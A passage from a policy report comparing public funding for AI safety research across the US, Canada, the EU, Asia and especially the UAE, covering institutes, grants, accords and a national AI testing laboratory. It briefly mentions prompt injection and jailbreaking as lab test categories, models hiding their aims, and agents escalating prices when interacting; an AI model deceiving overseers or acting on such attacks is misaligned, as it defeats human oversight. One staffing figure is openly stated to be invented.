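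ABC News reports that the centre hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

That last change weakens the case for spending public money on it, because the public-good argument for safety research depends on other people being able to use the results. If the centre tests a model and tells only the White House, officials may make a better decision about that model, but universities, foreign institutes and rival companies learn nothing. Some results should stay secret, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, but a summary of how well a model's safeguards held up usually doesn't need to.

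In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

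Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. That money would have to come from outside Kratsios's office, whose annual budget the House Science Committee (2026) puts at $8.0 million, less than the centre's. A tester that reports to a president who wants American AI to win also has the conflict of interest that independent public research is supposed to avoid.

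### Research grants after the AI Action Plan

The American strategy document that does most for safety research is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Most of the plan is about building AI faster. One part, however, accepts that developers do not understand well how their most advanced systems work, and that this makes the systems hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends three steps:

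1. DARPA should lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with US CAISI and NSF.
2. The next national strategy for AI research should give priority to the same subjects.
3. Agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics look for flaws in AI systems.

The plan set no budget for any of these steps. AI Forge is the clearest result so far, since it involves the same three agencies and covers nearly the same subjects as the first step. Twenty teams at about $1.5 million each would cost about $30 million, three times what Congress allows for US CAISI. One year is short for interpretability research, and teams that find anything worth pursuing will need another source of money.

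Both agencies had funded work in this field before. In October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects on safe AI systems, part of it from Coefficient Giving. In 2024 it gave $9 million to a team led from Northeastern University to build a service that lets academics study the inside of large open-weight models without owning the hardware. DARPA had run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 and another on defending AI against deception. Since 2024 it has also funded research on mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. Some of the work AI Forge pays for would therefore probably have happened anyway through other programmes.

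NSF's future budget matters more than any of these programmes. If the president's 54% cut took effect, NSF would have to shrink almost everything, and a promise to favour interpretability would protect only a little of it. The House cut is smaller, and the Senate draft has no real cut. The House committee's report also encourages NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), but that encouragement does not set any money aside.

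Academics may get more help with compute. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that NSF launched in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools. The House committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent, and MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House passed a spending bill with $30 million for it. Obernolte wants the resource to help people develop "safe and trustworthy AI", and worries that without it only large companies could do advanced research. But the resource supports AI research of every kind, and $30 million would pay for only about 1,200 advanced chips for a year.

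The US government's larger funding promises are for using AI rather than making it safe. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to bring AI into government-backed science, 500 times US CAISI's annual budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the same day Kratsios told a House committee that total federal spending on research would fall in 2027. An American university seeking federal money for AI will find it much easier to win funding for speeding up drug discovery than for detecting whether a model is lying.

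### The White House Accord

The administration has put more effort into asking companies to fund their own safety work. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

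Reactions were mixed at best. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves.

Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in the week after the meeting, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). At its first session, the task force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way of reporting AI incidents. In December the White House gave the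 six companies until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

This costs taxpayers very little and could pay for some safety work. Six companies that need auditors will create a market for people who can test models, and the auditors will have a commercial reason to improve their methods. But auditors can only check for problems that someone already knows how to find. If there is no reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims, auditors will either skip the question or answer it badly. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Accountants work under the same arrangement, but with professional standards and legal liability that AI auditors do not have yet.

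Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar organisation that American stockbrokers fund through fees. An AI equivalent could support research by spending part of its members' fees on shared tests. But because the members would write the standards, they might choose ones they already meet.

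### Canada

Canada's programme is the closest to Britain's in design, though much smaller. The federal budget of April 2024 included C$2.4 billion for AI, of which C$50 million over five years was for a Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian CAISI) and most of the rest was for compute. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the industry department.

The Canadian CAISI has a budget of C$10 million a year (roughly US$7 million), nearly as much as its American namesake, though Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size. Its research has two streams. The National Research Council works on problems the government chooses, such as cybersecurity, and the research institute CIFAR runs a programme of about C$27 million for academics, who propose their own subjects.

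CIFAR gives small grants to individual teams and larger ones to groups that must produce something people can use. The first two such groups are helping courts recognise AI-generated evidence and reducing the errors that language models make with dialects of English. Both projects are useful, but neither addresses AI systems that pursue unintended aims, and a strict definition of AI safety research would exclude the second.

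Canada's most direct contribution to alignment comes through Britain, in the four Alignment Project grants that CIFAR pays for.

### The European Union

The European Union relies on law more than on grants. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. The AI Office has a unit for AI safety, but most of its other staff work on industrial policy, research and the rest of the AI Act. The office's total budget would therefore be a poor measure of European spending on safety.

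A better measure is the €9.08 million tender that the Commission opened in 2025 to get outside help with testing. It had six parts. Five covered particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over an AI system
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society.

The sixth was for software that officials can use to test AI agents. If the parts were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, a little more than the funding for one AI Forge team. The contractors build tests and advise the AI Office, so the money pays for evaluation. Only the part on loss of control is close to alignment, and it pays for measuring the problem, not solving it.

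Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives grants for safer AI. It gave about €7 million to the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies that started in 2022 and works on robustness, privacy and human oversight. A 2024 call offered about €15 million for explainable and robust AI. Applicants form groups from several countries, and the process is slow even compared with other public grants.

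These sums look particularly small next to the EU's infrastructure plans. In February 2025 the Commission said it would raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. That is about 2,000 times the value of the testing contracts.

France set up its own institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Doing this without creating a new legal body was quick and cheap, but it means INESIA depends on the resources the four bodies can spare.

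### Singapore

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced more than S$1 billion for public research on AI in general from 2025 to 2030 (*Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan*, 2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, divided it among fundamental research, applied research and talent (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*).

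The ministry calls this an additional investment, which is true only in a limited sense. JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* says the money comes from two national research plans that cover all of science. The investment follows a first round of more than S$500 million between 2019 and 2023, so annual spending on AI research roughly doubles, from S$100 million to S$200 million.

Safety falls under responsible AI. The government will set up new research centres in public institutions, and People Matters lists responsible AI as one of their four priorities, along with AI that uses fewer resources, new AI methods and general-purpose systems. The announcements do not give responsible AI its own budget. If fundamental research gets a third of the S$1 billion and the four priorities share it equally, responsible AI would receive about S$17 million a year. The true figure could easily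 be half or double that, and some of it would go to fairness and privacy. The S$1 billion total is probably more than ten times what Singapore will spend on AI safety.

Singapore's older and clearer commitment is the S$50 million it gave the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. The centre became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. It studies how to make models behave more reliably and tests them, including in Asian languages that American developers tend to neglect. Singapore has more influence on the field than this budget suggests, partly because it is one of the few places where American and Chinese scientists readily meet. One of those meetings produced the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.

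### Japan, South Korea, India and Australia

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States. It belongs to a public agency for information technology, and about ten ministries and agencies take part. It has mainly produced guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI. The institute had only around 30 people at the end of 2025, when the government said it would double that number and aim eventually for about 200. If Japan can recruit that many, the institute will be comparable in size to AISI.

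South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its legal position is firmer than most because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly provides for a safety institute. A minister can still cut its budget but can't quietly abolish it. The House bill would give US CAISI the same protection.

India has the clearest example of a large AI programme that spends very little on safety. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Of this, ₹205 million, or 0.2%, is for "safe and trusted AI". That would pay for one and a half AI Forge teams for a year. The government chose eight projects in the first round, on subjects such as making a model forget data, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. In January 2025 it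 announced an AI safety institute that would work through universities instead of building a laboratory.

Australia helped launch the international network of safety institutes in 2024 but did not announce its own institute until November 2025. The government promised A$29.9 million for the institute and planned to open it in early 2026. The institute advises ministers and regulators and tests new systems. Australia has no leading developer of frontier models, so its testers will depend on foreign companies or institutes for early access.

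### China and the $8.2 billion fund

Chinese state spending on AI safety is hard to measure, and one published figure is wrong. Judd Rosenblatt, who called on Trump to fund alignment research, wrote in a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* commentary that China had created an $8.2 billion fund for research on controlling AI.

The size and date match the National AI Industry Investment Fund. A state fund for the semiconductor industry and a Shanghai fund manager registered it in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan (then $8.2 billion). Its registered business is private equity investment and managing investments and assets, meaning it buys stakes in AI companies and expects a return. It may come to own part of a company that does some safety research, but its purpose is to build up China's AI industry.

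The mistake may come from translation. In policy documents, the Chinese government often calls for technology that is *anquan kekong*, which can mean "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". The phrase frequently refers to technology that China can rely on without foreign suppliers, but someone reading it in English could easily think it refers to the control problem that alignment researchers worry about. Rosenblatt used the fund to argue that Beijing takes alignment more seriously than Washington does, which may be true, but an industrial investment fund is not evidence of it.

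China does pay for safety research in other ways. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and in 2025 it worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to publish a framework for managing the models' risks. The National Natural Science Foundation has had a programme on explainable and general AI methods since 2021. Authors in China wrote 12% of the safety articles in ETO's count, and the state often pays researchers there.

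The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, appeared in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and a think tank under the industry ministry. The association gives foreign governments a point of contact, but its members do the research and pay for it from their own budgets. Working out how much China spends would require going through each of those budgets, and most are not public in enough detail.

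### What the international network shares

China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement lists four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and help for countries with less expertise. Members share results "as appropriate", so each decides which to share.

Joint tests have been the most practical result. In an exercise published in 2025, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers found they could not fully trust another AI model to grade the models' answers. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

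Sharing results in this way saves money. Suppose ten institutes each spend $200,000 testing a model in a different language. Each then gets $2 million worth of results for $200,000. A small institute like Kenya's, which could not afford to run all ten tests, benefits most. But the arrangement works only if most members have staff to contribute, and it gives no member a reason to fund research that takes years.

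The network has no research fund of its own. At its launch in 2024, members and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including ways to recognise fake images, with each controlling its own share. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come through the aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name describes its work better, since the members mostly develop and compare tests. Countries that want research on how to align the models that fail those tests have to fund it themselves.

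## What the United Arab Emirates funds

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) invests more in AI than most countries of its size, but it seems to have no published budget for AI safety research. Its ministers have issued principles and signed declarations, its cybersecurity agency has opened a laboratory to certify AI systems, and its research institutes have published some safety work. In July 2025 a government school in Dubai proposed a national AI safety institute, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have set one up.

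### Who decides and who pays

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. The federal government, led by Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, writes national strategies and rules. Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil, pays for most of the AI research and makes most of the large investments.

The federal government appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first AI minister in 2017. His portfolio has since grown to include the digital economy and remote work (Cabral, 2024, *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology*). None of the eight objectives in the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 is safety research. Most are about attracting AI businesses, training people and using AI in industry and government, and the last is strong governance and effective regulation. Sheikh Mohammed wrote in the strategy's foreword that the country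 "will build an AI economy, not wait for one" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing*).

| Body | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI minister | Federal government | National AI policy |
| Cyber Security Council | Federal government | Security rules, and oversight of the testing laboratory |
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Ruler of Abu Dhabi | AI policy and investment plans for the emirate |
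| Advanced Technology Research Council | Abu Dhabi government | Research strategy and funding |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | The research council | Applied research, including the Falcon language models |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | Abu Dhabi government | Teaching and research |
| G42 | Private company with state and foreign shareholders, including Microsoft | Data centres, cloud services and language models |
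| MGX | G42 and Mubadala, a state investment fund | Stakes in AI companies and data centres |

TII is the research council's applied arm. In October 2026 it released three models built around Arabic and Emirati culture (الاتحاد, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق «فالكون إماراتي» ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026). The UAE Embassy in Washington (2024) describes MBZUAI as the world's first graduate school to specialise in AI.

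The same few people run several of these bodies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, G42 and MGX. The council's other members in early 2025 included Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Faisal Al Bannai, who leads the research council (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*). A later resolution kept Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, as his deputy (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*).

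If these people wanted a safety programme, they could approve one much faster than the US Congress could. They would also be paying researchers to look for faults in products they own, sell or host.

### AI investment and safety spending

The large sums in announcements about the UAE pay for other things.

| Announcement | Sum | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Investment framework with the United States, 2025 | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Investment in the US, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing |
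| MGX | About $100 billion (target) | Stakes in AI companies, data centres |
| Abu Dhabi's digital government strategy, 2025–27 | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) | Cloud computing and AI in public services |
| AI for Development, 2025 | $1 billion | AI projects in Africa |
| AI safety research | No published sum | |

The New Lines Institute (2026) puts the framework with the United States at the centre of the two countries' cooperation on AI. The framework is a ten-year plan, and its total includes projects that may never happen. The MGX figure, from UAE Preferred's *MGX*, is the amount the fund hopes to manage, not the amount it has spent. The digital strategy aims for "100% AI integration" in Abu Dhabi's online services, according to the country profile *United Arab Emirates*. All three are meant to give the state an asset or a working service, which a grant for alignment research would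 not do.

Some public money reaches safety research through salaries at TII and MBZUAI. Neither body publishes a breakdown, so the figure of twenty people used here is invented. If that many worked on safety full time, at the $400,000 each assumed earlier for government staff, the cost would be $8 million a year, a little more than Canada spends on its institute. A country without a safety budget could therefore still be spending a meaningful amount on safety research.

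Online figures need checking because some machine-written pages wrongly attribute to the UAE a S$1 billion research plan that is Singapore's and covers all kinds of AI research, not just safety.

### Principles and declarations

In 2024 the UAE published a charter of twelve principles for developing and using AI. According to the government's summary, the safety principle is that AI systems should meet "the highest safety standards", and the country "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". Another principle calls for human oversight to correct errors and biases.

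The charter is more useful as a statement of intent than as a rule. It does not identify the highest standards or name an agency that could order a company to withdraw a system. It also provides no funding, so a researcher who wanted to study how AI systems hide their aims could cite it in a grant application but would have no obvious fund to apply to.

In October 2024 the Cabinet approved a policy on AI for its diplomats, with safety as one of six principles. *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites two things as evidence that the country takes safety seriously. These are the creation of the Cyber Security Council and the country's membership of the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary international guidelines for AI developers that the G7 began in 2023. If the government had a substantial safety research programme, it would presumably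 have mentioned it in that document.

The UAE government's *National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* also sets minimum security requirements for organisations that adopt AI, such as protecting algorithms and watching for threats. These requirements should make AI in hospitals and power stations harder to attack, but an organisation could meet all of them and still use a model that misleads its users.

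In November 2026 the UAE took part in international initiatives on AI that do not count as safety funding. It signed a French-led declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Later that month a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, attended an AI safety summit in Barbados, which الاتحاد's *نورة الكعبي تشارك في قمة بريدجتاون الخاصة بسلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في بربادوس* (2026) describes as an effort to strengthen international cooperation.

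The third, the San Francisco Declaration, concerns supply chains. The UAE signed it on 15 November with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten countries agreed to protect sensitive technology that a hostile state could steal or buy for military advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. That group might eventually discuss how to protect models from theft, but the declaration does not fund research on making them safe.

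### The National AI Test and Validation Lab

The country's most concrete safety measure is a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that tests AI systems before organisations use them. The Cyber Security Council, which governs the laboratory, announced it in May 2026 with two technology companies (Mid-East.Info, 2026). Open Innovation AI supplies the testing software, and Cisco supplies the network and computing equipment, with Nvidia chips. A third company, Emircom, helped with the project. The partners did not announce the laboratory's cost or how they share it.

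TradeArabia's *UAE sets up National AI Test and Validation Lab* lists six kinds of assessment:

- whether a model is robust and safe
- whether attackers can manipulate it, either with instructions hidden in a document it reads (prompt injection) or with wording that gets round its safeguards (jailbreaking)
- whether it leaks private data
- whether anyone has tampered with the model or its components
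- what an AI agent could do with the tools it has access to
- whether the system complies with Emirati rules.

Systems that pass receive a national certification mark, which is meant to assure regulators and customers that the system is secure. The laboratory serves government bodies, banks, hospitals, energy and telecoms companies, and Emirati developers who want to show that a product meets national requirements before they sell it.

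The tests draw on four international sources. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems. The American standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of common weaknesses in language models and agents. These sources give the laboratory a sound basis for finding problems that security engineers already understand, but none contains a reliable test for hidden aims.

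The laboratory was already working when the partners announced it, and they expected it to be examining tens of thousands of agents a year within months. Abed Benaichouche, the chief executive of Open Innovation AI, spoke of up to hundreds of thousands. At 50,000 a year, it would have to test 200 every working day, and 25 people could give each agent only an hour. Software must therefore do almost all of the testing. Automated testing is a sensible way to look for known weaknesses in many similar products, but it is very different from the weeks a specialist team might spend on one frontier model.

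A certificate also goes out of date. Benaichouche said that "securing AI cannot be a one-time exercise", since models change and new attacks appear every week. A bank that bought a certified agent in January could be running different software by June. The announcement includes no expiry date for the mark and no explanation of what happens when a developer updates a certified model.

The head of the Cyber Security Council, Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, wants every AI system in the economy to be "secure, trustworthy and aligned with our national policies". Alignment researchers use "aligned" differently, and by their definition a system could be misaligned even if it followed national policy in every test.

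The laboratory's value as research funding depends mostly on whether it publishes what it learns. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* describes assurance for Emirati regulators, businesses and citizens, but no plan to share tests or results. If the laboratory examined 50,000 agents and published anonymous statistics on which attacks worked, it would have one of the best collections of such evidence anywhere. Publishing only a list of certified products would leave most of the benefit with the companies that passed.

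### Safety research at TII and MBZUAI

Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* lists AI safety and evaluation among TII's subjects, and researchers at TII and MBZUAI have published work that would count as safety research under many definitions.

*How secure is AI-generated code*, which Norbert Tihanyi of TII and colleagues released in 2024, measured how often language models write software with security flaws. The researchers collected 331,000 small C programs written by nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini Pro and TII's own Falcon. They checked each program with a bounded model checker, a tool that turns the program into a logical formula and searches for an input that would make it fail within a fixed number of steps. Any such input is a concrete example of the flaw. If the tool finds none, the program may still fail after the step limit.

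At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, with little difference between models. This percentage is a poor guide to current AI systems because the models are now several generations old and the programs were in C, which makes some mistakes easy that other languages prevent. The method remains much more useful because it relies on a mathematical check instead of another AI model's output. TII also deserves credit for including its own model, Falcon, in the comparison. The paper covers AI security and reliability but not models' goals.

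Yasser Ashraf and colleagues at MBZUAI studied harmful answers from language models in Arabic. Their *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, also from 2024, has 5,799 questions. Some ask directly for harmful help, some disguise the request, and some are harmless but contain sensitive words. The harmless questions matter because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers tested five models and found large differences in how safely they behaved.

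They also assessed answers on sensitive topics from both the government's and the opposition's points of view. For example, an official might consider advice on organising a protest dangerous, while an opposition member might think the real harm is refusing to give it. A single safety score would hide that disagreement. A state university published this test with both viewpoints even though the UAE punishes some public criticism of its government. A national laboratory that certifies AI against national policies would probably use only one of them.

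MBZUAI has also helped safety researchers elsewhere by releasing unusually complete models. It worked with American companies on Amber, a small language model that comes with its training data, code and about 360 copies saved at different stages of training. Most developers release only the finished model or nothing at all. Researchers can use the saved copies to find the stage at which an unwanted behaviour appeared and examine the training data from that stage.

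This work doesn't amount to a safety programme. The two institutions have a three-year research partnership, but its subjects are cybersecurity and smart cities, according to TRENDS MENA's *AI partnership to boost Abu Dhabi sustainability efforts*.

### Testing groups of AI agents

The Emirati project that looks most original is a way to test how AI agents behave together. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi that the emirate's main sovereign wealth fund supports, is developing it with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST). According to Middle East AI News' *ADIA-LIST alliance tackles multi-agent AI risks*, LIST already runs a sandbox, a closed environment where it tests single models for bias, robustness and performance in different languages. The partners want to extend the sandbox to groups of agents and study how better instructions and rules could correct the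 problems they find.

Agents that behave sensibly alone can behave badly when they interact. Suppose two companies each use an agent to buy electricity, and each agent always offers 5% more than the other's last bid. That rule might look reasonable in a test of one agent. But from a starting price of $100, twenty bids would take the price above $260.

Testing agents together is difficult because there are so many combinations. Twenty different agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The 50,000 agents that the national laboratory might examine in a year could form about 1.25 billion pairs. Researchers could not test them all in a sandbox, so they need a theory of which groups are likely to cause trouble. Such a theory would be a public good, because no company has much reason to study how its product behaves alongside other companies' products.

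The partners announced no budget. Luxembourg's finance minister and a senior official of ADIA Lab attended the signing, which suggests political interest but gives little idea of how many researchers will do the work.

### What TII and G42 have promised

In May 2024 TII and G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, alongside Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers (Stickings, 2024, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*). Under the commitments, which nobody can enforce, each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and explain how the company would keep the risk below it. If a company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model.

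G42 published its framework in time. The first dangers it covers are models helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. When a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous in either field, G42 must restrict its use more strictly and protect it better against theft. The company also launched an X-Risks Leaderboard, which scores AI models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. All three scores concern what a malicious person could do with a model, not whether the model might cause harm in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it.

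Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer, leads the company's governance board for frontier AI. Intelligent CIO Middle East also lists him as chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that develops language models and built the safety tests. If a dangerous test score threatened to delay an Inception product, he would have to decide, as head of the board, whether to hold back his own company's work. G42 could easily fix this by appointing someone else to lead the board.

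TII has been slower to publish a safety framework. METR's December 2025 comparison of published frameworks covered twelve companies, including G42 but not TII. TII's models are well behind the frontier, so the danger from the delay is probably small. But TII gives away its models' weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, so it is more important to decide before release whether a model is safe.

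G42 has since joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. In *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, Combs (2026) quotes Peng Xiao as saying that "frontier open models are essential". Openness has some merit for safety research, since academics can study open models without a company's permission. It also serves the commercial interests of a company that sells the computing power to run them.

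### The proposal for a safety institute

The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a public policy school in Dubai, has made the fullest case for a national programme. MBRSG's *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) argues that the UAE has become a major site for AI infrastructure without becoming a leader in AI security, and that a UAE AI Safety Institute would close the gap. It claims three advantages for the country:

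1. The UAE is already strong in cybersecurity, particularly in detecting and stopping threats.
2. Competing AI powers trust it as a partner.
3. The state is investing in AI infrastructure on an unprecedented scale through MGX and G42.

The institute would research advanced AI security, develop verification mechanisms, and coordinate with other countries. The school's summary of the brief gives no budget or staff numbers.

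Cybersecurity is the best documented of the three advantages, but it would help with only part of AI safety work. Cybersecurity specialists can protect a data centre, guard a model against theft and test it for prompt injection. Research on interpretability or deception would need people with other expertise.

Verification is the most promising item on the list. The American government let the UAE buy advanced chips on condition that they did not reach unauthorised users, and the brief presents the institute partly as a way to meet that obligation. A device that could prove where chips are and what they are running would therefore have a buyer from the start, and could later help countries check compliance with an agreement to limit AI training. Few other governments have both a reason to pay for such a device now and a very large data centre to test it in.

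By early December 2026 there was no sign that the government had adopted the proposal. The UAE did not help found the international network of safety institutes, although Kenya and Singapore did. The National AI Test and Validation Lab does part of what the school wanted by testing systems and protecting them from attack. But it certifies products for use in the UAE, whereas Britain's institute examines frontier models before release and pays outside researchers.

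MBRSG's *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness* describes a related project at the school, a planned worldwide database of AI safety tools, covering policies as well as technical methods such as interpretability. Researchers in London, Paris, Dubai and Beijing have helped compile it, and the school intends to publish it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A good database would help a new funder see which problems already have several teams working on them and which have none. The work is cheap, and the school mentions no budget for it.

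### Whether the UAE could fund safety research at scale

Money would not be the obstacle. With the unit costs used earlier for other governments, a respectable programme might look like this:

- an institute with 50 staff, for $20 million a year
- 40 open grants to researchers anywhere in the world, for $24 million
- 1,750 advanced chips, for $44 million.

The total of $88 million a year would be slightly more than the planned annual budget of Britain's institute, and less than a thousandth of what MGX hopes to manage. The $1 billion for AI projects in Africa also shows that the UAE will commit large sums to projects that benefit other countries.

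Compute is the more unusual asset. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the 1,750 in the example are 5% of that. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Washington raised the country's status in July 2026, which should make further purchases easier. Computer Weekly reported that the non-profit Falcon Foundation, which supports TII's open models, plans to provide computing resources for research. The foundation would be a natural place to start if Abu Dhabi wanted to reserve some chips for safety experiments.

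The country can also act quickly. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026), in *The new playbook for AI leadership*, attribute its rapid progress in AI to state coordination, long-term planning and sovereign capital. *AI Oases* similarly lists capital, energy and centralised government as advantages of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A small group of decision-makers who expect to stay in charge could promise a laboratory ten years of funding. That might attract American researchers, now that the president has asked to halve the National Science Foundation's budget.

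American and Chinese scientists also need somewhere to meet, and their governments may one day need a third country in which to test ways of inspecting each other's data centres. Abu Dhabi could serve both purposes because it has data centres and, at least until recently, good relations with both sides.

This last argument is weaker than it was. G42 sold its investments in Chinese companies and replaced its Chinese equipment to win American trust. The chips come with American conditions, so a UAE institute probably could not let Chinese visitors use them, even for safety research. The San Francisco Declaration commits the UAE to protecting AI supply chains as one of several "aligned partners" of the United States. Two of the advantages that MBRSG claims for the country therefore conflict, because the more American hardware the UAE has, the less convincing it is as neutral ground.

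American analysts aren't fully convinced of the country's loyalty either. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* warns US officials that the UAE has an interest in hedging between the United States and China, and suggests they ask what the Emirati government is doing to ensure that technology companies other than G42 also cut their AI ties with China. If such doubts persist, Washington might hesitate to let a UAE institute test the most capable American models before release. The institute could then have plenty of chips but too little access to the models it most needs to study.

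### Commercial interests and independence

The stronger doubts are about motive. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. G42 is building a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its main customers. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed agreements to use OpenAI's technology in government services and schools, after Sheikh Khaled met the company's chief executive, as reported in The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). If a state institute in Abu Dhabi found a serious fault in OpenAI's newest model, the finding would be bad news for a company that Abu Dhabi invests in, hosts and buys from, and some of the officials receiving the report would be responsible for all three relationships.

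Britain has a milder version of the same problem, since it accepts money and credits from companies that its institute tests, but British ministers answer to a parliament and a press that can embarrass them. The UAE has no elected government, and its newspapers rarely criticise official policy. An institute there would need stronger safeguards to be equally credible, such as foreign board members and a published right to release findings without the state's approval. None of the country's safety bodies seems to have either.

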